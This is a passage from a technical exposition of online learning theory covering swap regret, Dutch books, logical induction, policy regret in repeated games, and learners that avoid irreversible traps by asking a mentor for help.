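The factor K in the number of rounds rules out the construction when there are very many actions, such as all the possible routes through a city. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, found ways to avoid this factor. Dagan and colleagues' method does not need a finite number of actions. If some rule can keep external regret low, another can keep swap regret low.

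Piliouras and colleagues note that the newer methods need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to bring swap regret down to ε per round. If the number were simply exp(1/ε), an accuracy of 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds and an accuracy of 0.01 about 10^43. The Blum–Mansour construction needs only 100 times as many rounds for the same improvement. The newer methods are therefore useful when the set of actions is enormous and a rough guarantee is enough, while Blum–Mansour is useful for a precise guarantee over a small set.

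### Private information

Mansour and colleagues show that when a learner has private information, such as a bidder's value for an item, an opponent can beat its own Stackelberg value even if the learner keeps swap regret low separately for each value of the item.

The opponent plays Up or Down. In each round the learner is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and only the learner sees which. Type 1 earns 1 for naming the opponent's move and 0 otherwise. Type 2 can bet on Up or Down, winning 1 if the bet is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or abstain and get 0. The opponent earns 1 when type 1 names its move correctly and 1 when type 2 abstains.

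If the opponent commits to a fixed mix, type 2 abstains only when Up and Down are equally likely, and then type 1 is right only half the time, so the opponent's best average is 0.75. Suppose instead that the opponent plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second, while type 1 always names the right move and type 2 always abstains. The opponent then averages 1. Neither type has any swap regret, because type 1 is always right and type 2 would win and lose equally often by always betting on either move. As in the toll game, some learners with a schedule and a fallback would play this way and still meet the guarantee for each type.

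The learner as a whole had the information to do better, because type 1's choices distinguished the two halves and type 2's did not. Polytope swap regret, the stronger measure that Mansour and colleagues proved sufficient to prevent this, treats a complete plan, such as "name Up if type 1, abstain if type 2", as a single action. Replacing "abstain" with "bet on Up" in that plan, and with "bet on Down" in the other, would have gained half a point per round. (When the learner randomises, there may be several ways to split its behaviour into plans, and the definition uses the split with the least regret.)

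However, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible values. A bidder with 20 possible bids and ten possible values has 20^10 plans, about 10 trillion, and this number appears under the square root in the bound on polytope swap regret. Mansour and colleagues conjectured that exponential dependence is unavoidable for this measure. They left open whether the measure, which is sufficient for safety, is also necessary.

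*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduces another measure, profile swap regret, which has both properties. It is low when one can split the record of play into parts in which the learner's plan was close to a best reply to the opponent's mix. Computing it from a given record is NP-hard, so probably infeasible for large games, but efficient learners can keep it to the order of √T.

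### Play that never settles

Low swap regret constrains how often players use each combination of actions, but not the order in which they use them. In rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, two players who take turns best-replying to each other cycle through the six untied pairs forever. The resulting frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, although neither player settles on one action.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that the path of the players' probabilities can even be chaotic. In their game, six players with two actions each all follow the continuous-time version of Hedge. Each player's total swap regret stays bounded, so the average falls like 1/T, yet tiny differences in the starting probabilities grow quickly.

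The theorem requires two groups of three players to start as exact mirror images. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly chosen starting point meets this condition with probability zero. In their simulations, a slight asymmetry drove play away from the chaotic path and into one of several cycles, and the size and direction of the asymmetry determined which one. An observer who knew only that swap regret was low could not have predicted the cycle. Still, no player could have raised their average payoff by more than a vanishing amount by replacing some actions with others.

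## Total losses that grow while the average loss vanishes

All the guarantees so far, including those for swap regret, concern an average per round. An average can go to zero while the total grows without limit. There are also two totals to consider, since a learner's total payoff and its total regret can move quite separately. (Some payoffs in this section are negative.)

| Situation | Rounds | Total payoff | Total regret | Average regret |
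|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1 per round; any learner | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4; Hedge | 10,000 | 4,970.5 | 29.5 | 0.003 |
| A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4; Hedge | 1,000,000 | 499,706 | 294 | 0.0003 |
| The lead alternates; Follow the Leader | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4,999.5 | 0.5 |

The learner in the top row loses as much as possible but has no regret, because no other action would have done better.

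### A coin that no rule can beat

No rule can keep total regret below a fixed number on every sequence. Suppose that in each round a fair coin toss determines which of two actions pays 1, while the other pays 0. The next toss doesn't depend on anything the learner has seen, so every choice has an even chance of being right. Every rule's expected total payoff over T rounds is therefore T/2.

The better action in hindsight earns more on average than any rule does. With two rounds, the winners are equally likely to be AA, AB, BA or BB, and the better action earns 2, 1, 1 or 2. That averages 1.5, while any rule averages 1.

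For longer games, let D be the number of rounds A won minus the number B won. The better action earns T/2 + |D|/2. D is a random walk that moves up or down by one with each toss, so for large T the average of |D| is close to √(2T/π). The expected regret is half of this, √(T/(2π)), which is about 40 at T = 10,000 and 400 at T = 1,000,000.

Since 40 is an average over all sequences of tosses, every rule has some sequence on which its expected regret is at least 40. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) prove in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* that the smallest worst-case regret a rule can achieve is within 0.6 of √(T/(2π)) for any T. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) explains that an opponent can't do better than toss the coin, because Thomas Cover found a rule in 1967 that keeps regret to about √(T/(2π)) on every sequence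 of this type.

Cover's rule plays the trailing action with the probability that it would finish ahead if a fair coin decided all the remaining rounds, counting a tie as half. Halfway through 10,000 rounds, an action that trails by 100 points gets a probability of about 8%, close to Hedge's 8.7%. With 100 rounds left, an action trailing by the same amount gets almost zero under Cover's rule but still gets 8.7% under Hedge.

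Hedge's worst-case regret over a long game is close to its bound of 59, so about a third of it is avoidable with two actions, but almost none is avoidable with many. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses a separate coin to set each action's losses and shows that, as the number of actions K and the number of rounds T grow, the expected regret of any rule approaches Hedge's bound, √(T ln K / 2).

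This growth depends on the best action continuing to make mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) considers a learner who makes yes-or-no predictions using advice from n experts, the best of whom makes k mistakes. The lowest achievable expected number of mistakes is k plus a term of order √(k ln n) + ln n. In the coin game, k is nearly T/2, so the excess over k is of order √T. If one expert never makes a mistake, the excess is of order ln n, however long the game lasts.

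### Regret without a mistake

A Bayesian betting on a coin she knows is fair expects T/2 points over T rounds, whatever she chooses. Her expected regret is about 40 points after 10,000 rounds and 400 after a million, even though she satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory. Those 400 points are what she would have gained, on average, by knowing in advance which action would be luckier, and nobody could have known that. Growing regret is therefore not by itself a sign of incoherence.

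A loss is a sign of incoherence if an agent could have avoided it for certain, given what she already knew. The clearest case is accepting a set of bets that loses money however events turn out, when she could have declined them.

### The bookmaker

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. He can do this because her two probabilities add up to more than 1.

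A no-regret learner has no stated probabilities, but the bookmaker can still offer it tickets. Each day the learner can buy the rain ticket, the no-rain ticket, both or neither. On a rainy day these choices earn 40 cents, −60 cents, −20 cents and 0. Buying neither earns 0 every day, so any overall loss equals the learner's regret against always buying neither.

Hedge's bound depends on the largest difference between two payoffs in the same round, which is $1 here. With four actions, Hedge's expected loss is at most $83 over 10,000 days. If the only choice is to accept or decline a bet that can win or lose up to $1, the limit is $59 over 10,000 days and $589 over a million. These limits hold whatever the bookmaker offers, even if he knows the rule and changes his offers in response.

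The average loss per day falls as the game gets longer, but the total loss has no fixed limit. A bookmaker who offers Hedge a certain loss of $1 every day takes $29.50 from it over 10,000 days and $294 over a million, the same amounts that Hedge loses to a single dominated action.

This bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit from an agent who never accepts a sure loss, but he can still profit if her beliefs are wrong. The agent who kept calling heads because she was sure it had a 90% chance would pay 90 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 10 cents for one on tails. These prices are consistent, so no Dutch book is possible, but she loses 90 cents on every heads ticket if the coin always lands tails. Hedge is more vulnerable than she is to losses from inconsistent prices, but it is much better protected against wrong beliefs.

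A more refined rule can make the learner's loss much smaller. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) describes one whose regret against an action is at most √(V × C) + C. V is the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between the learner's payoff and the action's, and C grows only like ln ln T. Suppose the bookmaker's offers never win. The learner's loss in each round is then between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the loss, and V is at most the total loss L. Then L ≤ √(L × C) + C, so L is at most about 2.6 × C. Since ln ln T is 2.2 at 10,000 rounds and 2.6 at a million, this limit on the loss hardly grows.

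### Growing stakes and limited wealth

The $59 limit assumes that stakes never exceed $1. Hartline's regret bound is proportional to the range of the payoffs, so raising every stake tenfold raises the bound tenfold. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses that have no fixed maximum but are rarely very large, and finds that the minimum regret for any learner also grows in proportion to their typical scale.

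If stakes rise slowly, the learner's regret can still shrink over time as a share of the total staked. Suppose the stake is t points in round t, and the learner knows this beforehand and sets its learning rate accordingly. Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most about 340,000 points, or 34 per round. The stakes total 50 million points, so the regret is at most about 0.7% of them.

If stakes double every round, regret does not shrink as a share of the total staked. After ten rounds the stakes add up to 1,023 points, of which 512 come from the last round. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two actions wins each stake. The action that wins the last round always finishes ahead, and it earns 512 plus half of the other 511 on average, or 767.5. Any learning rule earns 511.5 on average, so its expected regret is 256, about a quarter of the total staked. The share would also be about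 a quarter after 100 rounds.

Limited wealth raises a similar problem. A learner with $100 can cover an expected loss of $59 over 10,000 rounds, but not $589 over a million. It could cut its stakes to 17 cents, which brings the limit down to $100 but also cuts its winnings from good bets to 17%. (What happens to a learner who actually runs out of money is a matter for the next section.)

A better solution is to let the stake depend on past results. Suppose the learner sets aside $10 and stakes 2% of its current balance on each bet, up to the whole bet. It then loses at most 2% of its balance in any round, so the balance never reaches zero and the learner never loses more than $10, however long it plays.

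This ceiling reduces the learner's gains when the bets are good. If every bet wins $1, the learner takes about 80 rounds to reach full stakes and ends up about $40 behind someone who accepted every bet in full. Over 10,000 rounds, it ends up at most about $145 behind, compared with $59 for Hedge. If the percentage is smaller for longer games, the worst-case shortfall grows only slightly faster than √T, so the rule is still no-regret.

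### Logical induction

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. But in de Finetti's version, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. For example, a bookmaker who has computed a distant digit of π could sell bets on it. To be safe, a person would have to know every logical truth.

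*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement so that a computer could meet it. A reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share worth $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems.

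A trader is a strategy that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. Its decisions must vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that prices exist at which the trader can't profit. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning those that can compute each day's strategy in time polynomial in the number of days.

On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proven so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means the trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

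Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked about $10 by then. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the reasoner.

This standard applies to total gains, so a trader that gained √T dollars over T days without risk would exploit the reasoner, even though its average daily gain would approach zero as T grows. But the definition sets no limit in advance on how much a trader may gain before the reasoner corrects its prices.

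Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The method tests traders as follows:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and give each one many versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A version with budget b scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
2. Combine them all into one large trader, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
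3. On day n, set prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all time. After weighting, the other versions can lose at most $2 between them, so the weighted gain of any single version is less than $3. The version of trader k with budget b therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars if it starts trading on day k. This bound doubles with each place down the list. It is about $98,000 for trader 10 with a $5 budget and about 8 × 10^30 dollars for trader 100 with a $1 budget.

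Most guarantees for logical inductors concern only the limit. Suppose an efficient program writes down a new, hard-to-prove theorem each day. A logical inductor's price for the day-n theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, often long before the proof appears. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader starting with a single dollar could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents. But the guarantee doesn't specify when the prices become accurate. On any particular day, the inductor may still give 60% to both a sentence and its negation. Anyone could change its prices on finitely many days and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

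### Bounded inductive agents

Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. An agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward exceeds the agent's estimate, and tests it in selected rounds by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

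An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. Its total estimates minus its total rewards, divided by T, are at most zero in the limit.
- It covers every hypothesis on a given list. That is, it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or else the hypothesis's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

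Suppose that in each round the agent can take a certain reward of 0.3 or a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which it can't predict better than a coin toss. It always takes the 0.3 and estimates 0.3. A hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The agent violates the second condition because it has never tested this hypothesis. If it runs 100 tests, the digits yield about 50 in total and the promises add up to 49, so the hypothesis has a positive record. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.49 in all but finitely many rounds, and it must start taking the digit to avoid overestimating its reward. If a hypothesis promised 0.9 for the digit, its record would be about −40 after 100 tests, so the agent could keep rejecting it while still testing it occasionally.

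Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a poor record can eventually bid again.

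One suggested allowance for hypothesis i in round n is 1/(n × i²). Over 10,000 rounds, these allowances total about 16 points across all hypotheses, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most that much. But some hypotheses need a very long time to build up enough wealth to win. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises and delivers 0.5 per round, a better one promises and delivers 0.6, and the others promise nothing. The better hypothesis can win only after its wealth passes 0.5, which takes about 50 rounds if it is third on the list and about 3 × 10^21 rounds if it is tenth.

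A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the requirements and cuts the wait for the tenth hypothesis to about 660 rounds. It totals about 330 points over 10,000 rounds, however, so the agent's estimates can stay much too high for longer. This trade-off resembles choosing a learning rate for Hedge, but the definition permits either allowance because both work in the limit.

The agent has some protection against money extraction. If it can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount in each round, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of those amounts. Hedge gets the same kind of protection from "decline", but the agent's guarantee gives no bound for any finite number of rounds. The agent's average loss to a bookmaker vanishes, but its total loss may grow forever.

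### Why not simply require no regret?

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard for agents whose choices others can predict. In one of their examples, the agent can take a guaranteed ½ or an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the ½. An agent that always takes the ½ earns 5,000 over 10,000 rounds and has regret 5,000, because the other option would have paid 1 each time. An agent that always takes the other option earns nothing and also has regret 5,000. Bounded inductive agents learn to take the ½.

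Randomising can remove the regret if nobody can predict the random choice, but the agent may still earn less. The second example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone else has predicted. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more.

| Agent's choice | Payoff of option 1 | Payoff of option 2 | Agent earns in 10,000 rounds | Regret |
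|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Always option 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 0 |

Minimising regret here means earning a third as much. Some decision theorists would still choose option 2, because the choice can't change a prediction already made. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer is controversial.

### Can there be a promise for a finite number of rounds?

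Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim about prime numbers. They instead require only that an agent learn to do well over a long series of decisions. An agent that meets this standard must eventually bet at even odds on distant binary digits of π, but it may start out with any odds at all.

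They don't prove the claim, but there is a plausible reason for it. Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, so a short program that prints the correct answer would beat any amount of careful reasoning, but nobody can tell beforehand which program that is. It takes a long series of bets to distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess.

Guarantees for a finite number of rounds do exist relative to a list of hypotheses. Hedge's $59 is one example, and it extends to infinitely many hypotheses. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* gives hypothesis k an initial weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the regret against it at most of order √(T(ln k + ln ln T)), for every k at once. The learner has to run every hypothesis and see what each would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that only the reward of the chosen option is defined, so their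 agent can't make that comparison.

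## Choices that change later payoffs

External regret holds the other side's recorded moves fixed. This is right when those moves are coin flips or the payoffs were set in advance, but it can be badly wrong when later payoffs depend on the learner's earlier actions.

### A partner who never forgives

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Whatever one player does in a given round, the other earns more in that round by defecting.

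Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the partner cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever. A learner who always defects earns 5 in round 1 and 1 in each of the other 999 rounds, for a total of 1,004. The partner cooperates only in round 1. Against those moves, cooperating throughout would have earned 3, so the learner has no external regret. But the partner would have kept cooperating with a learner who cooperated throughout, and that learner would have earned 3,000.

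The cooperative learner has an external regret of 2,000, because its partner cooperates 1,000 times and constant defection against those moves would have earned 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret against constant defection. A no-regret learner can therefore cooperate in only a vanishing share of the rounds, whoever its partner is.

The same holds for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 per round (3 divided by 5), but their external regret grows in proportion to T. Two players who keep external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2.

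### Policy regret

Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t after the learner has played a_1, …, a_t. Then

external regret = max over a of [ Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) ] − Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t),

policy regret = max over a of [ Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) ] − Σ_t u_t(a_1, …, a_t).

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing a fixed action from the start, including the effects of the opponent's reactions to that action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, building on earlier work by Neri Merhav and colleagues. They point out that the benchmark in external regret is impossible, because it assumes the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another.

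Against the unforgiving partner, the two measures rank learners in nearly opposite orders:

| Learner | Earns in 1,000 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Hedge | about 961 | about 47 | about 2,039 |
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Cooperates, then defects in round 1,000 | 3,002 | 1,998 | −2 |

Hedge defects in round 1 with probability one half, and within five rounds it has almost always triggered the partner's permanent defection. It then cooperates for about 45 more rounds while the partner defects.

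*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. It does not against this partner, because a learner can earn close to 3,000 points only by cooperating in nearly every round, and each cooperation adds about 2 points of external regret.

A learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action after which the opponent always makes every action as bad as possible in the next round. If the algorithm keeps repeating that action, its regret stops growing, because no other action would have done better against those responses.

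The two measures agree when payoffs don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. The opponent who planned 500 Ups and 500 Downs to exploit the learner's rule fixed its moves in advance, so policy regret doesn't reflect that exploitation either.

### When a learner can control policy regret

Arora and colleagues prove that no rule keeps policy regret low against every opponent. For any rule, an opponent can choose payoffs based on A, the action the rule is most likely to play in round 1. Every action pays 1 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action pays 0 if the learner began with A and 1 if it didn't. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected total is at least 4,999 points lower than from always playing the other action. Its external regret is zero because all actions pay the same in any given round.

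The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. One partner may defect forever once the learner defects, and another may defect forever if the learner cooperates in round 1. Before round 1, the learner has no evidence about which partner it faces, and either opening move would make one of them defect forever.

The proof depends on an opponent who never forgets. Arora and colleagues call an opponent m-memory-bounded if payoffs depend only on the learner's current action and its last m actions. Tit-for-tat has m = 1, and so does a fixed cost for switching actions. Against such opponents, the learner can use mini-batches:

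1. Divide the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. Let a standard bandit rule such as Exp3 choose one action for each batch, and play it throughout.
3. Give the rule the batch's average payoff, as if the batch were a single round.

Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect actions from earlier batches, so the average mostly measures how the opponent responds to that action. Against tit-for-tat, batches of ten rounds have these average payoffs:

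| Previous batch | Cooperating for ten rounds | Defecting for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Defected | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Cooperation is now better in both rows, although defection is better in any single round. To learn this, the learner has to use the payoffs it actually received. If it calculated what defection would have earned against the partner's recorded moves, it would still prefer to defect.

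For Exp3 with K actions, the policy regret is at most about (m + 1) × (7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and m = 1, this bound is about 42,700 over a million rounds, or 0.043 per round. The external regret bound that Arora and colleagues use for ordinary Exp3 is about 3,100. They left open whether a better method could narrow the gap.

Policy regret still compares the learner only with fixed actions, not with strategies such as tit-for-tat that react to the partner. Liu and colleagues define repeated policy regret, which allows the comparison strategy to react and to change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low repeated policy regret. In the worst case, this regret also grows in proportion to T, so Liu and colleagues limit how much the strategies can depend on distant history and how much the comparison strategy can vary. Minimising it is computationally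 hard because the payoff is not a convex function of a strategy with memory. One of their algorithms assumes access to a solver for non-convex problems, another minimises a simpler approximation, and a third requires opponents to change slowly. In their experiments, learners reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each risks a loss if the other doesn't.

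Other researchers have extended policy regret to games whose state changes as the players act. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives an example in which the opponent always plays the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy, so minimising policy regret amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes limited memory. The opponent applies a fixed rule to the learner's last m policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has used the same policy m times in a row.

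### An action that ends all future payoffs

Suppose the safe action pays 1 in every round. Another action, the trap, pays 0 and makes every action pay 0 from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, learners fare as follows:

| Learner | Earns | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays the trap in round 1 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Plays the trap in round 5,000 | 4,999 | 1 | 5,001 |
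| Hedge | about 1 | 1 | about 9,999 |

After the learner plays the trap, every action has payoff 0, so no alternative looks better and external regret stops growing at 1. Hedge plays the trap with probability one half in round 1 and only slightly less often in the next few rounds, so it avoids the trap for about one round on average. Its external regret is far below the 59 points its guarantee allows.

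A bettor who runs out of money is in the same position. Suppose she loses her last dollar in round 1,000, and the remaining 9,000 rounds offer bets that are certain to win. She can't place any of them, so her external regret against the options she still has doesn't grow.

Low swap regret doesn't help in either case. The learner who plays the trap would gain 1 point by replacing it with the safe action, so its swap regret is also 1. The learner who always defects against the unforgiving partner has zero swap regret, because replacing defection with cooperation in the recorded rounds would have lowered its total. Swap regret, like external regret, is calculated with the recorded payoffs held fixed. Arora and colleagues therefore define a policy version of swap regret that recalculates the opponent's reactions after each replacement, and show that mini-batching controls it when the opponent's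 memory is limited. By that measure, the constant defector's regret is 1,996.

Deleting dominated actions is safe when payoffs don't depend on earlier choices, but it makes the learner do worse with the unforgiving partner. Cooperation is dominated within each round, so deletion would leave only defection.

### Why an agent that must become optimal falls into traps

A learner could try to avoid traps by working out the long-term consequences of its actions, but it still has to discover those consequences. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every environment a computer program could simulate. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap counts as optimal.

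Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the next attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would never become optimal in that environment. To keep its guarantee, it must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

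Suppose one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. The agent is therefore certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to reach destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers rewards close to the maximum forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for the known agents of this kind even without that assumption.

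The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and an agent that ruled out some environments in advance could avoid it. The result depends on requiring success in every environment, much as Hedge's early plays of a worse action come from requiring low regret on every sequence. Cohen and colleagues stress that the guarantee they study is weaker than low regret measured from the start, because it ignores all earlier losses. Even so, an agent can't meet it without taking fatal risks.

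### What an expected utility maximiser would do

An expected utility maximiser with a long horizon counts the later effects of her choices, so she isn't bound to try everything. She does only as well as her prior allows, however. (The bounded inductive agents of the last section aim only at the present round's reward, so they lack even this protection.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose she gives probability q to the unforgiving partner and 1 − q to one who always cooperates. Always defecting has an expected payoff of 1,004q + 5,000(1 − q), while cooperating until the last round yields 3,002 with either partner. She should cooperate until the last round if q is above 50% and always defect if it is below. At q = 40% she defects, and has a 40% chance of ending up with 1,004. If she believes that her choices have no effect on her partner, she defects whatever else she believes.

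For the trap, suppose a safe action yields 0.5 per round for 10,000 rounds, and she believes an untried action has a 60% chance of yielding 1 in every round and a 40% chance of ending all payoffs. If her utility is the total payoff, she takes the untried action, because its expected total is 6,000 and the safe action's is 5,000. She satisfies every axiom even though, by her own estimate, she has a 40% chance of earning nothing.

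Cohen and colleagues work through a case where caution could lose reward. Action 0 always gives ½. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown round and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that the change never comes. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a learner tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so she never tries it again. If the change comes in round 150, she will get half the reward she could have had from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable, given their theorem, to give up exploring.

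### Asking a mentor for help

An agent can judge an action without trying it by using a prior or advice from someone who already knows the environment. Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. When it keeps control, it chooses what looks best under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that its rate of handing over control goes to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. These results don't establish that Mentee is safe, because it can still make a fatal mistake while acting on its own beliefs.

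In a test of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was small, and the mentor never made a fatal mistake.

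Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. A small average risk isn't enough, because a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds leaves a survival chance of about 0.005%. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both this total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

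They first prove that no learner can achieve both in general. Suppose a million situations arrive at random along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in any other. A learner that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1-in-20,000 risk, but about 450,000 of them leave the learner a survival chance of roughly 0.001%, while the mentor is perfectly safe.

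Their positive result relies on three assumptions:

- The mentor has a fixed policy and demonstrates its action when asked. It needn't be optimal, but the guarantee is only relative to its own record.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. Using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between them.
- The learner knows a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. The class must be simple enough for ordinary online learning to succeed on it, and for some classes the situations must also be sufficiently random.

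The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the possible policies and updates Hedge when it asks the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one.

If situations have n dimensions, the regret bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, n = 1 gives a regret bound of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the bound is about 0.5 and the number of questions is about 720,000, so the learner would ask in most rounds and the bound would be weak.

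This version only requires the learner to avoid catastrophe, and its regret compares the learner and the mentor in the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) also requires high reward, in an environment where actions determine which situations come next and nothing resets. It starts the mentor and the agent in the same place and compares what each earns along its own path. Suppose one action leads to a good state forever and another to a bad state forever. If the mentor takes the first and the agent takes the second, the agent's regret is T − 1. A measure that followed only the agent's path would show no further regret, because the agent's actions in the bad state make no difference.

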